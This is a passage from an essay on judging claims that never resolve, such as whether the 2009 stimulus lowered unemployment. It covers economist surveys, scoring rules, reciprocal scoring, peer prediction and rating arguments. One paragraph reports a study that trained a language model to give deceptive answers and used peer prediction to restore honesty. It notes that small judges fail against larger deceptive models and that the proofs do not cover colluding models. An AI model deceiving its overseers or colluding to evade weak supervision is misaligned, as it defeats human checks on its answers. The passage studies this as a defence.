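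When the panel voted again on the unemployment claim in 2014, 37 economists agreed, one disagreed and none were uncertain, according to Econlib. Equitable Growth's *Well, a Nice-to-See Consensus on Fiscal Stimulus…* (2014) identifies the dissenter as Alberto Alesina of Harvard, who had agreed in 2012. The two dissenters in 2012 were Lazear and Caroline Hoxby, also of Stanford. By 2014 each of them had either changed their mind or not voted, so the stronger consensus may not mean that anyone was persuaded.

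### How much a consensus is worth

The stimulus vote was not unusual for this panel. In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) studied the panel's answers to 80 questions and found that only 6% went against the consensus. On 32 questions, nobody took the opposite side from the majority. Their definition of consensus is generous because it does not count "uncertain" answers as dissent. They treated one question about the Federal Reserve as showing consensus even though 41% of the panel was uncertain, because everyone who took a side disagreed with the statement. By the same standard, about 6% of the answers on the unemployment claim and about 14% on the worth claim went against the consensus.

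The panel agreed more where economists had done more research. Questions with a large academic literature drew 25 percentage points fewer uncertain answers and 8 points fewer dissenting ones than questions with no literature. Gordon and Dahl found no sign of rival camps based on where panel members worked or had trained. The most divisive question was whether fracking would significantly increase American exports of manufactured goods, a subject with little research and no obvious partisan divide.

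They reasonably take this as a sign that economists' views follow the evidence, though economists may also write more about questions they can answer, or learn the same answer from the same papers.

Critics doubt that the panel represents economists as a whole. Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* objects that the panel's 41 members were hand-picked, and cites a wider survey in which economists who voted Democratic and those who voted Republican often gave quite different answers. The Econlib writer, who would have answered "uncertain" on the stimulus, also thought the panel unrepresentative. Even a representative group could lean one way. Half of the researchers in the immigration project wanted looser immigration laws, and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones. Borjas and Breznau warned in City Journal that a scientific consensus can be biased.

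A consensus is worth most when its members reach their views independently. Suppose that an economist has a 60% chance of judging a claim like the unemployment claim correctly, whether it is true or false. One economist's agreement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If 33 economists agree and two disagree, all independently, the odds are multiplied by

1.5<sup>33</sup> / 1.5<sup>2</sup> = 1.5<sup>31</sup> ≈ 290,000.

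But if all 33 took their answer from a single report that was 60% reliable, their agreement would count as only one piece of evidence. Two independent dissenters would then outweigh the 33, because the odds would be multiplied by 1.5/1.5<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.67.

The real panel was between these extremes. Nordhaus referred readers to the Congressional Budget Office's studies, and Austan Goolsbee told them to read the official reports on the act. Robert Hall of Stanford wrote that "all reasonable models have this implication", but warned that the models leave a lot out. An economist who votes based on those models adds little to the models themselves. No one knows whether 60% is the right figure, because economists have a record of checked answers only on questions that resolve, not on claims like this one.

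Agreement in the many-analyst studies is more independent because the organisers had people work separately. But the analysts in each study used the same dataset, so if the survey behind it asked a misleading question, a hundred careful teams could all reach the same wrong answer.

### Whether disagreement means there is no answer

All this disagreement does not mean that these questions have no right answer. Suppose a programmer creates data for 100 imaginary regions, in which a jobs policy raises each region's chance of gaining jobs by exactly 10 percentage points. She makes struggling regions more likely to adopt the policy, hides the program, and gives the data to 70 teams. The teams have to guess how to allow for the struggling regions, so their estimates will differ, perhaps by a lot. The right answer is still 10 points, because she wrote it into the program.

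Agreement does not prove that there is an answer, either. If every statistical agency used the Laspeyres index, they would all report a 75% rise in the shopper's prices, but whether her prices rose would still be indeterminate.

A disagreement among analysts is more informative once we know what resolves it. If they agree after specifying the outcome, the people and the alternative they have in mind, they were answering different questions, and the original wording may have had no single answer. If they agree after checking each other's code, someone had made a mistake. If they would need a new experiment to agree, the evidence was weak. In the last two cases, the disagreement gives no reason to doubt that the question had an answer.

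Disagreement would be stronger evidence that there is no fact to find if it persisted despite a precise question, complete evidence and flawless work, as it does between Ann and Raj. No study of real data can meet those conditions. Among these studies, the final round of the immigration programme project came closest, because every team had the same cleaned data and was asked to make the same comparison. One team still estimated that the programme lowered full-time work by 81 percentage points, and another estimated that it raised it by 65. Error is a far more plausible explanation for such estimates than the absence of a fact.

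Estimates for the unemployment claim vary for equally ordinary reasons. Economists have one recession to study and no experiment, and they do not always say what they are comparing the act with. Their disagreement is a good reason to distrust any exact figure, but it does not strengthen the philosophical doubts about whether a true answer exists. The claim that the act was worth it also depends on a rule for weighing gains against losses, and people could agree on every effect of the act and still disagree about that rule.

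## Scoring judgements on questions that never resolve

A consensus of economists would be easier to interpret if we knew how often each of them had been right before. Forecasters can build up such a record when their questions resolve, meaning that an agreed event or record settles the answer. The usual way to mark them is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, her penalty is

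(o − p)<sup>2</sup>.

Her score is the average penalty over all her questions, so lower is better.

Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that unemployment will fall next month. If she reports 0.7, her penalty will be 0.09 if it falls and 0.49 if it does not, so she expects a penalty of

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, she expects

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

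If a forecaster's real probability is q and she reports r, her expected Brier penalty is q(1 − q) + (r − q)<sup>2</sup>. She cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only if she reports what she believes. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes as one that gives forecasters an incentive to report their true beliefs. Some natural alternatives are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), a forecaster whose real probability is 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

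The Brier score also depends on the answers being recorded correctly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that scoring rules stop being strictly proper when some questions resolve wrongly or ambiguously. If the organisers record the wrong answer 10% of the time, our forecaster does best by reporting 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 instead of 0.7.

The unemployment claim has no recorded answer. An economist who gives it 90% should get a penalty of 0.01 if the stimulus act lowered unemployment and 0.81 if it did not, but nobody knows which. Evaluators have to score something else, because averaging the two penalties using her own probabilities, which gives 0.09, would also give a perfect score of zero to anyone who claimed to be certain, whichever side they took.

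### Records on questions that do resolve

One substitute for scoring these judgements directly is to trust people who do well on similar questions that resolve. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In 2005 he reported that, on average, they were less accurate than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Those who explained most things with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. Later tournaments, funded by an American intelligence research agency, identified "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records.

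Choosing the similar questions is hard. In *This is how to settle public debates*, Tetlock gives the example of a 2014 bet between two economists, Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan. Cowen bet that American unemployment would not fall below 5% in the next 20 years. Two years later it was 4.9%. Cowen admitted he had lost, but said he felt like the winner because the share of people with jobs had barely risen. Tetlock recommends that opponents agree in advance on a large cluster of small, precise questions. Defenders and critics of the 2009 stimulus could forecast jobs, wages and borrowing after the next few spending bills. If one side did much better, that would be some reason to trust its view of the 2009 stimulus, though the next recession might work differently.

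Simulations can get closer to the original question. The organisers can run a simulated economy twice, once with a stimulus and once without, so questions about what would have happened otherwise do resolve. According to *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), superforecasters were surprisingly well calibrated on simulations of complex social systems as well as on real events, meaning that about 70% of the things they gave a 70% chance happened. But if a simulation's programmer assumes that public spending always creates jobs, forecasters who do well have learned the programmer's theory, which may be wrong about the real economy.

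A 2022 tournament tested whether short-run accuracy is evidence of good long-run judgement. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters were asked 172 questions about threats to humanity, of which 38 have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with forecasters' estimates of long-run risks. Accurate forecasters were therefore on both sides of the long-run disagreements, so readers could not use their records to decide which side to believe.

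The records were also hard to tell apart, because experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Both groups were surprised when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, which on a yes-or-no question would mean Brier penalties of 0.95 and 0.84. Both are very poor scores, since the worst possible is 1.

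A good record can also come from copying. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had caught up with superforecasters. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that no forecaster clearly beat the prediction market's current price on the questions in a leading benchmark that came with one. Anyone could have got a respectable score by repeating that price. No market will pay out on what unemployment would have been without the act, so a forecaster who relies on market prices has none to copy for that question.

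### Coherence between answers

Evaluators can also check whether someone's probabilities fit together, which doesn't require knowing any answers. Suppose an economist gives these:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| The act lowered unemployment | 80% |
| The act did not lower unemployment | 30% |
| If the act lowered unemployment, it did so by more than one point | 50% |
| The act lowered unemployment by more than one point | 60% |

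The first two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. The last is also too high, because 80% × 50% is 40%.

Even without knowing whether the act worked, we can show that the economist should change her first two answers. If it worked, her Brier penalties on them add up to 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. If it did not, they add up to 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13. Had she said 75% and 25%, the totals would have been 0.125 and 1.125, slightly lower in both cases. This argument assumes that the act either lowered unemployment or did not, so someone who follows Dummett might not accept it.

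Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten checks of this kind on AI forecasters. They measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster, and compared the results with Brier scores on questions that had resolved. The check on conditional probabilities, which our economist failed with her 60%, was the most informative. Its correlation with the Brier penalties was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. The check that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 100% was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

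Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models tested, failed that simpler check more than half the time. A pair of answers failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its denial.

These correlations come from a small number of models, and they arise partly because better models are both more coherent and more accurate. Making a model more coherent does not necessarily make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues automatically adjusted a model's answers to remove inconsistencies, the answers became more consistent on the targeted checks, but the forecasts did not reliably improve. A forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

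Checking judgements for coherence can show that something is wrong, but passing the check is weak evidence that any of them is right. One economist could give the unemployment claim 80% and its denial 20%, another could give them 20% and 80%, and both would be coherent.

### Predicting another group's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing answer with the judgement of other skilled people. It works like this:

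1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and split them into two groups that cannot communicate with each other.
2. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group.
3. The organisers pay each person more the closer they get, usually according to the squared distance.

If I expect the other group to research a question carefully, my best guess about their answer will usually be my best guess about the truth. But Karger and colleagues point out that forecasters could also agree on an answer without doing any research. They imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. The three could all work hard and say 500 million, or all say zero without doing any work, and in either case nobody would gain by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always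 does the work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, they have to do the work too if they want the prize.

Someone who knows more than everyone else can get a worse score by reporting what she believes. Suppose the standard models say that the act lowered unemployment by 1.2 points, but one economist finds a flaw in them and concludes that the true figure is 0.3. If she expects the other group to miss the flaw, she should report 1.2. Reporting 0.3 would put her 0.9 points from the group's estimate, for a squared distance of 0.81.

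Karger and colleagues answer that large teams should share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. But economists who learned the same models from the same textbooks may all miss it for the same reason, in which case their chances are not independent.

The first experiment tested accuracy, so it used questions that would resolve. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast the end-of-month values of ten quantities, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. The organisers promised some participants prizes based on Brier scores, and others prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no reward for accuracy.

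On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. The difference between the first two could easily have been chance (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring was slightly but significantly worse (p = 0.03). *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that this design is closer to a related method in which a trusted forecast stands in for the answer, because the online participants were predicting the superforecasters' forecasts but the superforecasters were not predicting theirs. The result shows that trying to match a panel can motivate people to work carefully, at least when the panel is skilled.

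The second experiment used questions that nobody could actually resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams did not communicate but ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They also forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 without any new policy, a question that could later be answered approximately. Their combined median was 280,000, far below the actual number of about 379,000. The teams' agreement about the policies did not indicate that this forecast would be so low.

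Later research supported some of the policy rankings, such as the low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But several studies found little evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, though the forecasters had ranked them as the most effective single policy. The forecasters were judging a stricter order than most American states adopted, so the comparison is not exact. In an anonymous survey, 12 of the 19 participants who responded said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes had not.

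Karger and colleagues suggest using the method for long-range forecasts and for arguments about how history might have gone differently, which would include arguments about the stimulus. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes it for threats to humanity, where forecasters may wait decades to learn whether they were right. The 2022 tournament tried this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

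This might mean that the less worried people had better judgement. But people often assume that others think as they do. Someone whose views are close to the median will then predict the median well without understanding the subject any better, and someone with unusual views will do badly even if those views are correct.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a way to deal with private information. Forecasters report one after another, and the market has some chance of closing after each report. When it closes, it pays most of them according to how close their forecasts were to the final one. Since the last forecaster can learn from all the earlier reports, an economist who has found a flaw in the standard models has a reason to reveal it, provided that later forecasters recognise that she is right.

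### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. An "expert" model, which can be quite weak, first estimates the probability of one model's answer, A<sub>t</sub>. It then reads another model's answer, A<sub>s</sub>, and estimates again. The second model earns

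log Pr(A<sub>t</sub> | A<sub>s</sub>) − log Pr(A<sub>t</sub>).

Suppose the expert thinks the first model had a 50% chance of giving the answer it actually gave, and raises this to 80% after reading the second model's answer. The second model earns ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 points. It earns nothing if its answer leaves the expert's estimate unchanged, and loses points if its answer lowers it.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Each model then does best by answering honestly as long as the others do, and no other equilibrium leads to higher scores. With a large and varied enough group, this is still approximately true even if the models start with different beliefs. The proofs do not cover models that collude.

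In their main experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a small model to judge answers directly worked much less well, and such judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. However, the experiment used questions on which researchers could check accuracy, and the model had been able to answer many of them before its deceptive training. Nobody has shown that any model has a right answer about the stimulus that this kind of retraining could recover.

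Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. A person who gives answer k scores

ln(x̄<sub>k</sub> / ȳ<sub>k</sub>) + α Σ<sub>j</sub> x̄<sub>j</sub> ln(y<sub>j</sub> / x̄<sub>j</sub>).

Here x̄<sub>k</sub> is the share of people who gave answer k, and ȳ<sub>k</sub> is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The person's own prediction for each answer j is y<sub>j</sub>, and α is a positive number that sets how much predictions count. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part is never above zero and reaches zero when the person predicts every share exactly.

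The first part encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who thinks the stimulus worked usually expects more people to share that view than a critic does. She should therefore expect her answer to be more common than people predict on average.

The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec and two colleagues published in 2017, uses the same two questions to choose an answer for the group. Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 100 people respond like this:

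| Answer | People | Average prediction for "yes" | Average prediction for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 80% | 20% |
| No | 40 | 70% | 30% |
| Everyone | 100 | 76% | 24% |

A majority vote gives the wrong answer, but 40% said no when people had predicted only 24% on average, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the rule correctly selects it. This works here because people who know about Harrisburg also know that many others don't. If everyone who gave the same answer also made the same prediction, the truth serum with α = 1 would give each person who said no about 0.51 and each person who said yes about −0.34.

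The rule can also choose a false answer. Suppose 90 of 100 economists correctly say the act lowered unemployment, 10 say it did not, and on average they predict that only 5% will say it did not. "It did not" is then surprisingly popular, so the rule picks it. The ten might know something the others have missed, but they might instead belong to a school of thought larger than most economists realise.

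*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which adapts the truth serum for training language models, notes that honesty may not be the best strategy when there are only three respondents. Scores also have no lower limit if someone predicts that nobody will give a certain answer and somebody does.

### Honest answers and shared errors

A method can give people a good reason to report honestly without showing that their beliefs are true. The Brier score also compares forecasts with events, so an honest forecaster who is often badly wrong gets high penalties. The formulas for coherence, reciprocal scoring and peer prediction use only people's answers. If the act had affected unemployment differently but everyone had given the same answers, these scores would be the same.

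Suppose the act had no effect, but every economist trusts a model's estimate that it lowered unemployment by 1.2 points. Each economist gives 95% to the claim that the act lowered unemployment and 5% to its denial, so they all pass the coherence test. Under reciprocal scoring, both groups predict that the other's median will be 1.2, and nobody gets a penalty. Under the truth serum, they all say that the act worked and predict that everyone will agree, so they all score zero. They would get the same scores if the model were right. Their records on other questions might reveal the model's error, but only if the model also makes bad forecasts on questions that resolve.

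Language models often share errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both accept it is

p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)).

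If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, as Gorbett and colleagues found for the models' written answers, this rises to about 2.1%.

They also tested how many shared errors a coherence check could catch. In their example, two models judge the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, each contradicts itself, and even an evaluator who knows no arithmetic can tell that they have made a mistake. If both accept only the second, they are just as wrong but consistent. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers.

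Choosing models from different developers helped only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues used one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the different-family pairs still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs.

Discussion may not remove shared errors either. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of models that reasoned before answering reached near-total agreement on a reworked version of a familiar problem, usually on a wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found four genuine cases among 198 problems in which every model on a panel gave the same wrong answer. In one, about a particle accelerator, all the models made the same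 false assumption. The researchers could identify these errors because they had the correct answers.

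## Rating an argument without knowing whether its conclusion is true

Coherence checks, reciprocal scoring and the truth serum all use people's answers but not their reasons. Yet someone who has no idea whether the stimulus act lowered unemployment may still be able to tell that one argument about it is better than another.

### What makes an argument good

In the philosopher Trudy Govier's well-known test, an argument's premises must be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient grounds for it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) applies this test to the reasoning of AI models. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) group these criteria under logical quality and list dialectical quality separately. Dialectical quality is how well an argument helps to resolve a disagreement, which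 depends partly on how it answers objections.

An argument can do well on all of these criteria and still have a false conclusion, as the careful economist's did, and a terrible argument can have a true one.

Ocampo and colleagues use a separate term, rhetorical quality, for how well an argument persuades people. It depends on the speaker's credibility, emotional appeal and style. A story about one teacher who kept her job might win over more voters than a comparison of fifty states, though it supports the unemployment claim far less. *This House Debates AI* (2026) found that when a language model debated human experts, raters generally scored it higher than the humans for clarity and confidence but no higher for evidence.

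It is hard to tell how reliable ordinary ratings of arguments are. Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 language models on 13,952 comparisons in which an online worker had chosen the better of two arguments. The best model agreed with the workers only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But only one worker had judged each pair, so nobody knows how well a second worker would have agreed with the first.

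High agreement between judges can also be misleading. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, two AI judges applying Govier's criteria agreed 89.6% of the time. But most of the models they judged hardly ever failed, and two judges that pass nearly everything will usually agree, even if neither can spot a bad argument.

### One argument on each side

Suppose a defender of the stimulus act argues that states given more of the money gained more jobs than similar states given less, so the act lowered unemployment. Reynolds argued that the act raised unemployment by extending unemployment benefits, because people who can draw benefits for longer take longer to find work.

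| Criterion | The comparison of states | The argument from benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable premises | Anyone can check the job figures, but the states may not have been as similar as the defender thinks | Reynolds cited research on the effect, but it may be smaller when there are few jobs to find |
| Relevance | New jobs can lower unemployment | Longer searches raise unemployment |
| Sufficiency | Some states may have gained jobs at the expense of others | The spending may have created more jobs than the benefits cost |
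| Response to objections | The defender could check whether neighbouring states lost jobs | Reynolds would need to estimate the hiring and subtract it |

Both arguments fall short on sufficiency, but the second has the larger gap because Reynolds left out the main way the act was supposed to work. As they stand, the comparison of states is the better argument. This verdict is only about the two arguments, and a critic could reverse it by estimating the hiring and finding it small.

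### A collection of rated critiques

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tried to make such verdicts systematic. Their dataset covers what they call conceptual questions, which have no answer that anyone can realistically look up and no agreed method for finding one, but which people can make progress on by debating arguments. Most of philosophy and parts of politics are like this.

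Cooper and colleagues mainly argue that, on questions that cannot be settled, arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, especially in the context of what others have already said. For example, one objection to utilitarianism is that it breaks down when the total amount of good is infinite. This is a sensible reply to someone who proposes utilitarianism without limits, but nearly irrelevant if they propose it only for finite cases. A reader can see this without knowing whether utilitarianism is correct. Cooper and colleagues add that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet people on both sides often agree about which arguments are important.

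The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, and language models wrote about half of the critiques. Raters scored each one from 0 to 1 on several dimensions:

- Centrality is how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.
- Correctness is the share of the critique that is true.
- Clarity is how well a reader can pin down what the critique means.

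They also gave an overall score, and noted whether the critique contained irrelevant material or attacked more than one thing.

The rubric defines centrality and strength by how much a critique reduces belief. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the act's spending created jobs and, independently, a 50% chance that its tax cuts did. She then puts the chance that at least one of them did at 75%. If a critic completely refuted the claim about tax cuts, that chance would fall by a third, to 50%, so the critique has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critic only half refuted the claim, the strength would be 0.5 and the chance that the tax cuts created jobs would fall to 25%. The chance that at least one measure created jobs would then be 62.5%, a sixth lower than 75%, which matches 0.33 × 0.5. The product of the two scores therefore measures how far the critique refutes the whole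 position.

Under the rubric, appeals to authority add nothing to an argument's strength, so "Most philosophers think dualism is false" would score 0 as a critique of dualism. This makes sense for rating arguments, but a rater who applied it to the stimulus would have to ignore the 36 economists' vote, which is some evidence about the claim. So the ratings cover only part of what should affect someone's belief.

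### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first critique is that line 1 already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it full marks for centrality, since the argument would fail if this were a real problem. But they scored its strength at 0, 0 and 0.1. Line 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it could be true even if nobody ought to do anything. Claude Opus 4, a leading language model in 2025, missed this and gave the critique 0.9 for strength.

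Another critique attacks line 2. The argument works only if line 2 implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do, which is itself a moral claim. All three raters gave this critique 1.0 for strength. They could tell the two critiques apart without deciding whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is".

The high score for the second critique is more debatable than the low score for the first. The philosopher Mark Nelson defended this argument about Aunt Dahlia in 1995, and a defender could argue that line 2 merely describes one woman's beliefs as true. Whether that makes it a factual premise depends on what counts as a moral claim, which is a large part of the original dispute. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that disputed conclusions can affect ratings in this way. If a critique simply rejects a contentious assumption, a rater has to take some view of that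 assumption to score the critique.

### The test of agreement

To find out how much raters agree, Cooper and colleagues randomly chose 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, and two others rated some. Nobody saw anyone else's scores at first. The group then discussed the critiques for seven or eight hours over two meetings. They could revise their scores, but not just because others disagreed.

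The measure of disagreement is a weighted average of the gaps between two sets of scores. Half the weight is on the overall score, and 0 means a perfect match. Each row shows the distance from the group's final average:

| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Human raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Human raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The scores from before the discussion are better evidence, because people who talk for a whole working day often end up closer together whether or not they are right. Even those scores are not fully independent of the average, since it includes each rater's own final scores. A larger comparison avoids this problem by using 209 critiques that both Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated. Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by 0.139, while GPT-5's differed from them by 0.208.

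Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail. Discussion reduced all but three to a gap of 0.3 or less. In one of those three, raters still found each other's interpretations implausible.

Another critique concerned an argument that poverty does not make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. Its objection is that it is strange to call a person unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. One rater gave the critique 0.35 overall and the others gave it between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison.

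The last critique was of a proposal to move households so that every district matches the country's ethnic mix. The objection was that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters gave it overall scores from 0.13 to 0.70 because they disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have taken that right into account.

Cooper and colleagues also report that raters closely agreed on the strength of one critique, even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. This is the most direct support for their thesis, but it comes from a single critique. They give no comparable figure for how much the raters disagreed about conclusions in general, so the test shows that people can agree about arguments, but not how much harder it is to agree about conclusions.

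### Whose judgement the scores record

The raters were a few colleagues who wrote the rubric, chose the material and share an interest in decision theory and AI risk. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques. One of the positions is a blog post by Oesterheld. People with similar training may agree because they learned to admire the same kinds of argument. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results. The problem is common in this field. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found that datasets of rated arguments tend to include little information about their raters, who are not very diverse.

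A better test would be to recruit, say, libertarian and socialist economists who had never met and have them rate arguments about public spending before discussing them. If they agreed as closely as Cooper's group did, shared background would be a much less likely explanation.

In 2025, GPT-5 was the best model at ranking critiques of the same position, with an error of 0.080 compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Those results are now out of date. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the test, with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the new score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score about 85.

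In August 2026 the best models were still well below that, but Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to approach it within about a year. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on their wider index, with 73.6 out of a practical maximum of about 91. Judging arguments makes up 60% of that index, and the rest tests consistency and decision theory.

A model could also earn a good score without following the arguments, since most of the critiques by models are weak and most of the long ones by Cooper's group are strong. Writing style seems to affect some AI judges' ratings. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a mid-sized model gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques that the experts considered nearly worthless, but to only 10% of equally poor critiques by people. After training on the experts' ratings, it gave no such scores to either group, and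 most of its general improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques. Part of the original gap may be due to Cooper's group deliberately collecting critiques that were difficult for AI judges.

### Accepting an argument because of its conclusion

The thesis that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions assumes that people can judge the two separately. Psychologists have tested this assumption with syllogisms, short arguments whose conclusions either follow from the premises or do not, so researchers can use logic to check people's answers.

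*Memory, reasoning, and categorization* gives a pair of examples. If no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, it does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette. But many people say it does follow, since they know that other things are addictive. They usually reject an argument of the same form that concludes that some cigarettes are not addictive.

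Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, found this belief bias in all three of their experiments. Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015) gives these figures for how many people accepted each kind of argument:

| | Valid argument | Invalid argument |
|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusion | 92% | 92% |
| Unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 8% |

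In these figures, whether an argument was valid considerably affected people's judgments of it, but only when they did not like its conclusion. Even then, more than half rejected valid arguments.

The effect has replicated well. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that 157 participants were slower and less accurate when belief and logic conflicted. In *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, people were right 99% of the time when the two agreed and 55% of the time when they conflicted, barely better than guessing. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports a similar pattern, so replacing human raters with models does not remove the problem.

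Psychologists disagree about why believing a conclusion affects how people judge the argument for it. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes one theory, that people accept arguments for conclusions they believe and properly examine only the others. Another is that they rely on belief only after noticing that the premises allow a conclusion but don't guarantee it. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued in 2010 that a believable conclusion mainly makes people more willing to answer "valid", without making them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

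If Dube and his colleagues are right, ranking arguments for the same conclusion is safer than scoring them one at a time, because the conclusion raises or lowers all the scores together. Cooper's group ranks critiques of the same position this way. Ranking would not help anyone compare an argument for the stimulus with an argument against it.

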